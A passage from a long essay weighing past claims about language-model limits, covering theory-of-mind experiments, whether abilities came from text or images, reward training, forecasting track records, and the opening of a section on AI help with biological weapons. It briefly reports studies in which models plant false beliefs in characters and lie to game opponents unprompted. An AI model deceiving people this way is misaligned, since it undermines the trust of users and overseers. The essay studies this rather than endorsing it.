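People also get some of these stories wrong. Sahin and colleagues cite Strachan's finding that adults sometimes fail altered versions, and participants in Trott's study got about one in six of the ordinary ones wrong. So a model's mistake on an altered story is good evidence of a missing ability only if people reliably get that story right.

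In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested six models on new scenarios in which characters come and go while others move objects between containers. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When asked what a character with a false belief thought was in a container, the models were right 99.7% of the time. A model could answer this correctly by always naming the object the character had last seen, but the models were also right 95% of the time about whether the character knew the true contents. DeepSeek V3.1, a text-only model, scored 100% on the first question and 82% on the second.

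The claim that language models can't answer questions about false-belief stories is therefore "refuted". The claim that they can't answer questions about altered versions is "disputed", because the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the stories.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A model could get a good score either by working out what Sally believes or by applying a template. To find out which, Sahin and colleagues examined the insides of two models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It has 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to the current one. The researchers took pairs of stories that differed in one respect, copied one head's output on the first story into the model's run on the second, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer.

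In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner moves it to Juniper Lane after she drives away. In a paired story, she sees him move it. The network must then say where Alice would go to find the truck. Two largely separate groups of attention heads affected the answer. The first group, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the network's 48, responded to whether Alice's belief still matched reality. The second, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the name of the street.

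The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph. A photograph taken before the truck moved still shows it on Elm Avenue, but a photograph has no beliefs. They also tried short Python programs. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of the list a, so b keeps the old values when a changes, while "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so b changes too.

Much the same heads responded to the mismatch in all three tasks. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the similarity in the pattern of effects across heads was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and programs. Sahin and colleagues then measured how the output of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model was reading about Alice. The addition changed the model's preferred answer slightly more than a difference taken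 from belief stories did. A difference taken from Python programs had about 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had only 36% as much effect on programs as the programs' own difference.

This is strong evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had only learned how Sally-Anne stories end would probably not use the same heads for a Python list. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out a template, but it would have to be abstract enough to cover stories, photographs and programs, and a template that general is hard to distinguish from an ability.

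A sceptic could object that these heads are not specific to reasoning about minds. In people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. If theory of mind requires machinery specifically for thinking about minds, the study did not find it in the models, although it may have missed some. General machinery can still produce correct answers.

More importantly, the machinery doesn't include working out what Alice saw or heard, which a model must do before it can detect that her belief is out of date. These stories made that obvious. Ullman's transparent bag and Sclar's chains of messages made it harder to work out, which may be why models did so much worse on them. Sahin and colleagues used only simple stories from three templates, each with two possible answers, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

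### Keeping track during a conversation

Speakers in a conversation have to infer what the others know from what they say, and revise those inferences as they go. Few tests require a model to do this. One well-known test, FANToM, consists of questions about written dialogues between people who have different information, but a model that reads a finished dialogue doesn't have to decide what to say next.

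*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that ordinary questions overstate how well models keep track of characters' beliefs. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model can correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. The study therefore asked models to list every relevant belief of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored about 62, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference lists. Models had particular trouble working out who had access to which facts. However, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, after doing best on 21 stories that people had annotated. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the two models include as a relevant belief.

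The claim that language models are worse than people at following what others know during an exchange is "standing", but the evidence is thin. The most direct evidence comes from Decrypto, a communication game in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models played it worse than people, and even worse than simple programs that only compare the meanings of words.

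### Acting on a belief

Slater and colleagues reversed the Sally-Anne test. They gave a model a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, and let it move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. One solution is to put the marble in the basket while Sally is watching, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital, a military base and a wedding reception. Forty people passed two simple tasks to show that they understood, then did fifteen each by dragging and dropping.

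For the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the table compares acting with answering questions about a finished story that achieves the same goal.

| Model | Answered every question | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

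Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models at answering questions but well behind GPT-5 at acting, so ranking the models by their answers would have been a poor way to predict which could plant a false belief. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the people, though its success varied more across settings. Most models were much better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a good sign for safety, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, which real people wouldn't do.

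Ackerman found a similar gap between answering and acting. In his game, a teammate has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns the team one point. The model can first tell the teammate the contents, but the team then loses half a point, so telling is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise be wrong. Models that could state a teammate's beliefs almost perfectly chose correctly only about 64% of the time when they had to act without reasoning first. Always making the same choice would have scored 50%. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player believed, the models chose correctly 97% of the time, so they understood the rules but didn't use what they could have worked out about the teammate.

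When they reasoned in writing, the best of the 28 models in the full study were nearly perfect at every task. They also lied to opponents without being asked to, although the newest models from the leading developers did so less than earlier ones. One weakness remained in models that answered without reasoning. After leaving the room themselves, they often failed to account for the possibility that somebody had changed the container's contents. Newer models were no better at this than older ones.

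The prompt can make as much difference as the model. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round and people about 27. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 27.8. Without such a prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and it outscored them at a version of rock-paper-scissors, especially against the most sophisticated opponents. But those opponents were computer programs, so GPT-5 may have done well partly by spotting patterns in their moves.

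In 2024, the claim that language models had no theory of mind could be wrong about answering questions on stories and right about acting on what others believe, even for the same model. By 2025, GPT-5 could do both. But it was also trained on images, and the text-only DeepSeek models in Sohail and colleagues' study earned less than people in both games, so the verdict on acting is "overtaken". Training on images probably doesn't explain GPT-5's success, because all of these tasks were in text. Ackerman's results suggest that reasoning before acting mattered more.

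## Whether the abilities came from text

GPT-3 learned to add only by predicting text, but most of the models that proved later predictions wrong had post-training, and many also learned from images. A sceptic can reply that engineers supplied what text lacked. Cheng and Cotterell come close to this view when they call Bender and Koller's scepticism "prescient" in some respects, because the most capable models no longer train on text alone.

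Companies do now build models this way. But that saves the original argument only if what they add to the text gave the models a link between words and things outside language, and if models without that link fail.

### Four extra ingredients

Images and sound clearly provide such a link, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with such data.

Human ratings provide a much weaker link because they contain so little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, reports using 66,000 such choices, made by another language model, to train the model to be helpful. Together they carry at most about 8 kilobytes, the equivalent of a few printed pages. Ratings can change how a model uses what it knows, but they are far too few to teach it how the world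 works.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 support this. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after training on human ratings, using multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The score rose from 20% to 32% on one mathematics contest and fell from 67% to 58% on a calculus exam. The prompts included worked examples, which showed the version without this training what kind of answer to give.

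When a model is rewarded for correct answers, the information it gets depends on how those answers are checked. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so the check involves only text. In programming, a computer runs the model's code on test cases, and the result carries information about what the code does. The Java test excluded this kind of information, but running code doesn't teach a model about physical objects such as coconuts.

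Tools vary even more. A calculator or a search engine returns text, while a camera would give a model images of its surroundings. But tools can't explain success on a test that doesn't allow them, such as Corrêa and colleagues' planning test.

### What Bender and Koller exempted

Bender and Koller themselves said that some text contains more than form. In datasets for training reading comprehension systems, for example, a passage comes with a question and its correct answer, or two sentences come with the label "entailed", meaning that the second follows from the first. Because somebody has marked how one piece of text relates to another, Bender and Koller thought a sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from such data. They also counted unit tests in code as partial grounding.

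Ordinary web pages are full of similar material. A maths site prints a sum and then the answer, a quiz has a key at the bottom, and a forum marks one reply to a question as correct. Engineers sometimes add more, as OpenAI did when it mixed practice problems from two sets of maths questions into the text that GPT-4 learned to predict, although they made up only a tiny fraction of it.

If web text is more than form because it includes worked sums and quizzes, no large language model has learned from form alone. The claim about pure language models is then not refuted, but it applies to no system that anyone uses. If web text does count as form, the claim is false, because GPT-3 learned to add from it. Bender and Koller evidently took the second view, because they offered GPT-2's failures as evidence and GPT-2 had also learned from web pages. Their thought experiment allows worked sums too,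 since one islander could tell the other that three coconuts and five more make eight.

The exemption for labels creates a further problem for the argument, because labels are also text. A network that reads "entailed" after two sentences receives only one more word. If that word can carry information about meaning, so can "therefore", "in other words" and "no, I meant the other one", which people often write.

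### Adding images to a text-only model

GPT-4 can take images as well as text, and OpenAI reported its exam results with and without vision. The scores were identical on 25 of 34 exams. GPT-4 scored higher with vision on seven, including the mathematical part of the Graduate Record Examination (163 with vision and 157 without, on a scale from 130 to 170), and lower on two.

The comparison of GPT-4 with and without vision can't establish that images hardly matter, although it seems to suggest this. It shows what GPT-4 lost when it couldn't see the pictures in an exam, not what it would have lost by never training on pictures. Some of the exams contain no pictures. For written answers, the researchers described each picture in words and used the same responses for both conditions. In multiple-choice questions, the version without vision got a meaningless file name in place of the picture.

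A better comparison starts with a text-only model, trains it further on images, and tests both versions on the same written questions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, did this with 1,400 questions about the senses and the body. One is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back (higher). Another is whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

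| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain from images was 2.3 points, while the largest text-only model in the table scored 24 points more than the smallest. Even on the questions about sight, images added only 1.7 points to Qwen2-72B's score. Qwen-Max, which takes only text, scored higher on those questions than any other model in the study.

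People scored 86% and the best model scored 69%, so the models lacked some of the ability. Models had the most trouble with questions about rotating and cutting shapes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, answered "up" instead of "left" when asked which way the bottom half of a "3" opens if someone cuts it across the middle. Practice on written questions of the same type raised GPT-4o Mini's score from 58% to 79%, a far bigger gain than any model in the table got from images, but similar practice did little for Qwen2 models.

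The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and the image-trained ones had learned mostly from still pictures with captions. Yang and colleagues suggest that video or touch might help more. Images also help with some narrower tasks, such as matching people's ratings of words on visual scales. But a sceptic who credits images with the general success of language models would have expected a much larger difference than the study found.

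### Reasoning models without images

DeepSeek-R1, which solved some of the scrambled planning problems, is a useful test case because its developers describe its training data. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of plain web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Any knowledge from images in those answers reached the base model as text, just like the knowledge in the writing of people who have seen dogs and coconuts.

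An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is an even cleaner case. It went straight from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning, with no human ratings and no sample solutions to imitate. For each problem it wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward. The training method then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

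Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, well above the average for human competitors. It also began to write longer solutions and check its own work. The training used no pictures or human judgments of its answers.

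This method needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians grade proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, and trained a model to predict the grades. If the mathematician's grade was s and the model's was s′, the model's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. A model could earn this reward while inventing errors, so a second model checked whether the errors were real. The resulting grader supplied the rewards for a model that wrote proofs. In the last two rounds of training, only models graded new proofs.

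Using a great deal of computing power, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 contest for undergraduates, in which the best human score was 90. It is a slightly less certain example of learning from text than DeepSeek-R1, because it was built on a later base model, and the account of training on web pages and e-books doesn't cover that model. The mathematicians' grades were also an addition to raw text, like the labels in a reading test, but they were judgements about written arguments and exposed the model to nothing else.

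*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts DeepSeek's newer model, V4, about three to six months behind the leading models on standard reasoning tests. If V4 also learned from text alone, a lack of images can't have held back its reasoning by much more than that.

### Does reward training add abilities?

A sceptic could accept that R1-Zero never saw a picture and still argue that its skill came from the rewards, not from text. Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates abilities or brings out ones a model already has.

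Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it brings them out. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Models with reward training did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

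Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the contest problems it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also found that training a small model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model does extend what it can solve. Those solutions are text, so this is evidence that text can teach new ways of reasoning.

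*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reward training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the problems follow a curriculum. The formula for R1-Zero's training makes this plausible. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Practice on easier problems might improve the model enough to get one of 16 answers to a harder problem right, and it can then start learning from that problem.

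Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more reward training would change the result. They used 2,000 training problems in their own runs. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its training.

The distinction also becomes less meaningful on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If reward training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The base model arguably had the ability already, but it succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it.

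Neither answer helps the sceptic much. If Yue and colleagues are right, a model trained only to predict text could already find the solutions, so the ability came from text. If they are wrong, rewards add something new, but in mathematics they do so by comparing one piece of text with another. That would support a claim about pure language models, but it would do little to support the claim that mathematics requires contact with the world.

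### Refuted or overtaken

Most of the "refuted" verdicts stand because they count post-training on text tasks as learning from text. The table shows how much each verdict depends on this.

| Ability | Example | Training beyond next-word prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | GPT-3 | None | Refuted |
| Planning with scrambled names | DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards, sample solutions and ratings | Refuted |
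| Answering questions about false beliefs | DeepSeek V3.1 | Post-training on text | Refuted |
| Acting on what others believe | GPT-5 | Post-training and images | Overtaken |
| Answering detailed questions about a photograph | Models trained on captioned pictures | Images | Overtaken |
| Loading a dishwasher | Figure's robot | Robot data | Overtaken |

Someone who defends only the claim about pure language models can accept the first row and reject the next two. LeCun and Kambhampati can't use that defence, because their predictions were about language models in general. The "overtaken" verdict on acting on beliefs is the least secure of the three, because a strong text-only reasoning model might well succeed at those tasks. The photograph and dishwasher tasks are different because they involve something other than text.

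Whether an ability came from text alone usually matters little to a forecaster, since the companies that build the leading models can combine all four ingredients. In 2022, someone could have said correctly that text alone would not teach a model to explain a funny photograph, but the following year GPT-4 explained why it is absurd to plug a bulky old monitor connector into a phone. The source matters more when the missing ingredient is hard to get. Captioned pictures and checkable maths problems are plentiful, but Figure needed new robot data before its robot could load a dishwasher. Knowing that an ability depends on scarce data can help a forecaster estimate when it will arrive.

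## What the record adds up to

Of 24 claims about what language models can't do (or, in Searle's case, computers in general), 11 have fallen, meaning their verdict is "refuted" or "overtaken". Another 4 still stand, 3 are disputed and 6 are untestable. The times in the table are measured to a documented success, so a claim may have fallen sooner than the table shows.

| Who | When | Ability | Strength of claim | Verdict | Time until it fell |
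|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Simple sums | In principle | Refuted | Fell before publication |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | A useful reply about a coconut catapult | In principle | Refuted | 3 years |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Advice on facing a bear | In principle | Refuted | 2 years |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Working out what a program does | In principle | Refuted | 4 years |
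| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Matching words to photographs without paired examples | In principle | Refuted for broad categories | 6 years |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Detailed questions about a photograph | In principle | Overtaken | 3 years |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | Competition maths at a practical model size | Missing ingredient | Refuted | 4 years |
| LeCun | 2022 | Knowing that an object moves with its table | In principle | Refuted | 10 months |
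| Dziri and colleagues | 2023 | Long multiplication with written steps | In principle | Refuted | 2 years |
| Kambhampati and colleagues | 2024 | Valid plans without outside help | Missing ingredient | Refuted | 1 year |
| LeCun | 2024 | Plans for unfamiliar situations | Missing ingredient | Refuted | 1 year |
| Trott and colleagues | 2022 | Human-level reasoning about beliefs from exposure to language alone | Missing ingredient | Standing | |
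| Dziri and colleagues | 2023 | Staying accurate as numbers get longer | In principle | Standing | |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 2025 | Reliably finding the shortest plan | Report | Standing | |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | 2026 | Rating sensory words as people do | Report | Standing | |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Translating as well without paired sentences as with them | In principle | Disputed | |
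| Bender and Koller | 2020 | The original Java test | In principle | Disputed | |
| Ullman | 2023 | Altered false-belief stories | Report | Disputed | |
| Searle | 1980 | Understanding Chinese | In principle | Untestable | |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | Passing every sufficiently sensitive test | In principle | Untestable | |
| Browning and LeCun | 2022 | Human intelligence from language alone | In principle | Untestable | |
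| Sap and colleagues | 2022 | Social understanding, most effectively through scale | Missing ingredient | Untestable | |
| Kambhampati | 2024 | Planning that isn't retrieval | In principle | Untestable | |
| LeCun | After 2024 | Planning everyday tasks | In principle | Untestable | |

The table leaves out claims without a clear author, such as the claim that language models are worse than people at following what others know during a conversation. Such claims have no known start date, so nobody can say how long they have lasted.

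### How often do such claims fall?

Six of the eleven fallen claims fell within about two years. Someone who hears a new claim of this kind might want to know its chance of falling too. A simple estimate is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

where n is the number of past claims with a clear outcome and k is the number that fell. The formula comes from treating every possible share, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely at the start and then updating on the cases. With no cases it gives 1/2, and after a single claim that fell it gives 2/3. Here k is 11 and n is 15 (the eleven that fell and the four still standing), so the estimate is 12/17, or 71%.

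The formula requires claims that are independent of each other and typical of those a forecaster will meet, and these fifteen are neither. Bender and Koller made six of the eleven fallen claims, and all six rest on the same argument about form, so they all fall if that argument is flawed. Counting them as one claim lowers the estimate to 7/12, or 58%.

People also remember failed predictions better than successful ones. In Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a journalist who has covered the subject for six years describes bookmarking confident claims that language models can't do some reasoning task, and reasonably often finding that a leading model already could. Such mistakes make better stories than a sceptic's correct prediction that models will keep failing, because then nothing newsworthy happens.

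Cautious doubts are also easy to overlook, since few people would think of quoting them alongside stronger claims about "any pure LM". Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, accepted that enough data and computing could in theory produce a model whose messages nobody could tell from a person's. He doubted that anyone could afford it, but added that he might be wrong. He also named two tests that he expected models to fail. In one, the model is shown a finger pointing at a block in a tower and must say whether the tower would stand without that block.

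Suppose that the table misses four claims that still stand because nobody collected them. (The number is invented.) The estimates then change as follows:

| Which claims count | Fell | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 11 | 15 | 71% |
| With four more standing claims | 11 | 19 | 57% |
| With Bender and Koller's six as one | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| With both changes | 6 | 14 | 44% |

However, some of the standing claims may have survived only because they are recent. Two of the four date from 2025 and 2026, and only four of the eleven fallen claims fell within about a year. So even if every recent claim eventually falls, most would probably still be standing now.

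Vagueness is harder to correct for. The calculation leaves out six claims that are too vague to test. Counting them as standing would lower the first estimate from 71% to 52%, but they haven't passed any test, because no result could contradict them.

Even if the fifteen claims were a fair sample, they would be too few for a precise answer. Under the formula's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true share is between 48% and 89%. Given the possible biases as well, it seems safest to say that about half of claims like these fail, and perhaps more.

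### What language researchers believed in 2022

The people who publish bold claims may not be typical of their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP). The results come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". For models that also had access to images or robot data, the figure was 67%.

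The 51% is probably a little high for the field as a whole. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 61% of them agreed, compared with 31% of Europeans. If the survey had matched the association's share of Americans, agreement would have been roughly 45%. Either way, the field was split roughly in half over Bender and Koller's position, so there was no consensus for later models to discredit.

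Nobody can score those answers, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. They also asked a more concrete question, whether existing techniques, with all the data and computing that might become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. Respondents had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, the survey's biggest misjudgement of others' views.

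Engineers changed the training of later models as well as their scale, so the success of those models doesn't show that the 17% were right. But about half the respondents thought some important problems would require built-in representations of language structure, such as grammar or word senses, and none of the successes in the table depended on these.

### Older predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including a paper that Dreyfus wrote in 1965, seven years before *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly argued that the programs of the time couldn't handle ambiguous language or use context, and that the optimism about them would fade, as it had before.

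He went wrong when he generalized from the programs he had studied to what computers could ever do. He wrote that the boundary might be near, and that people would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods to overcome the problems he had identified. Several claims in the table went wrong in much the same way. GPT-2 couldn't add three and five, and GPT-4 was bad at planning, but neither failure was a good guide to what models would be able to do in the next few years.

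The optimists in the study had far better credentials. In 1955 four leading scientists, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Their forecast was badly wrong, although Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal well thought out and say that, by all reasonable measures, it should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's forecasts.

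They called Searle's claim "untestable", but they also drew a prediction from the intuitions behind his Chinese Room. It was that researchers who relied on simple symbol-manipulating programs would not succeed, and they count it as correct. This prediction is about a research method Searle disliked, and he might not have accepted that it follows from his argument, which allows for a program that behaves perfectly.

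The study's broadest evidence is a collection of 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. They looked little better than random guesses. Among forecasts of dates up to 2100, experts' forecasts varied about as much as other people's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of all 95 forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Research on expertise suggests this is because experts judge badly when they get little feedback. Someone who makes a claim about one task, such as multiplication, may find out within a year or two whether it was right, and so has a better chance of learning from mistakes.

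### Marcus's lists

Marcus's criticisms of GPT models come closest to a repeated experiment. In 2022, for *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020 and six that the original GPT-3 had failed in August 2020. The newer version got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored 4.5 out of six on the rest. The next year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 got all fifteen right.

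In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for the doorway. The original GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw, while the newer version's was to take the legs off the table.

Some improvement was likely even without a better model, because Marcus had selected prompts that a model got wrong. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a critic keeps the 50 or so that it misses. The same model will get about 25 of those right on a second attempt. This might explain part of the newer GPT-3's score, but it could hardly explain fifteen out of fifteen. For GPT-4, contamination is the bigger worry, since the prompts had been online for years. One reader found that GPT-4 did just as well on altered versions of a couple of them, but that is a very small test.

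Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. The two men therefore agreed on most of what would happen next, namely that old examples of failure would stop working and critics would easily find new ones.

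"We will find lots of failures" is too weak a claim about a broad ability to be much use, because people who looked hard enough could find lots of failures in a human expert too. A commenter on the GPT-4 post made the better suggestion that if a class of problems is going to stay hard, someone should be able to build a test of it that models keep failing.

Marcus later made a far more definite bet, with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so on the money alone he would need to be at least 20,000/22,000,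 or 91%, sure of winning. (Both have promised to give their stakes to charity whoever wins.)

Three of the tasks are to produce, with little or no human involvement, a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of these three. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 probably give him his best chance, though the judges would have to decide whether they count as paradigm-shifting science and how much people contributed.

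### Optimists' missed deadlines

Marcus has already been right about a smaller prediction, made in 2025, that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Jessica Taylor graded twelve forecasts for 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*, and his was the only one she judged fully correct. She judged ten to be false or mostly false. Nine of those overestimated AI, and the tenth was her own doubt, from 2023, that models would be able to solve a certain kind of word puzzle that is easy for people.

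The failed forecasts include one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that in August 2026 Musk forecast superhuman performance at every digital task by the end of 2027. The field has long produced such forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who predicted in the 1970s that machines would reach the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

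AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts five settled forecasts, one of which succeeded, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same formula as before gives an estimate of 2/7, or 29%. But the site collects the loudest predictions, and Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress. Both collections probably make optimists look worse than they are, just as lists of failed "never" claims make sceptics look worse than they are.

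The 29% also isn't comparable with the 71%, because an optimist who sets a deadline is wrong if the ability arrives a month late, while a sceptic who says "never" is wrong if it arrives at any time. For example, one forecaster in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that a model in a particular OpenAI series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematical problems, in 2025. None did, but OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Someone who had taken the missed deadline as evidence that these problems were out of reach would have been wrong within nine months.

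Forecasts can also be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported in early 2026 that an estimate for the end of that year was already out of date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, on at least some attempts, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

### Which claims fall fastest?

Specific examples of what models can't do seem to be disproved sooner than claims about broad abilities. LeCun's table example was disproved after ten months, and by 2023 models could answer all fifteen of the Marcus prompts that Alexander retested. But this is partly a matter of logic, since a model can't have all of a broad ability before it can do the easy parts. It is also much easier to agree that a model has answered one question than that it has mastered common sense.

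Broad claims can also be disproved quickly. In March 2025 Carlini listed four supposed limits of language models and judged that models had already partly overcome three, including the inability to reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. The fourth was that models can't produce new knowledge. He called this perhaps the last barrier he could think of, but found it hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. Fourteen months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which is new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

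AI may also master checkable tasks sooner than open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. METR's staff likewise saw no use in any of the tests that models had designed.

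The table gives this pattern little support. Claims about sums, program outputs and plans failed, and all three are checkable. But a program can also check whether a plan is the shortest or a very long sum is right, and the claims about those tasks still stand. A better reason to believe in the pattern is that reinforcement learning works well with checkable answers. That makes slower progress on open-ended tasks plausible, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop, since a model can also learn from a trained grader, as DeepSeek's proof-writing system did.

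Open-ended claims may also last longer simply because people can't agree on when they have been disproved. A program can check in a second whether a plan works, but Marcus and Brundage's judges may need months to decide whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

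## Hands-on laboratory skill and biological weapons

Some biosecurity specialists doubt that AI could do much for someone who wants to make a biological weapon, because the work depends on hands-on skill that no text contains. The claim applies Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to a case where being wrong could lead to many deaths. Most of the earlier claims were about tasks a model does itself, such as adding or planning, but here a person does the laboratory work and the question is how much the model helps. Researchers call that help "uplift".

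### The case from past weapons programmes

The historical evidence comes mainly from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She studied the large American and Soviet programmes and three smaller, secret ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues review the book and set out its argument in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016).

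The argument that biological weapons require hands-on skill starts from a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear materials behave predictably, but living organisms change and are sensitive to how people handle them. Having the right starting material therefore helps a biological programme less than it would a nuclear one.

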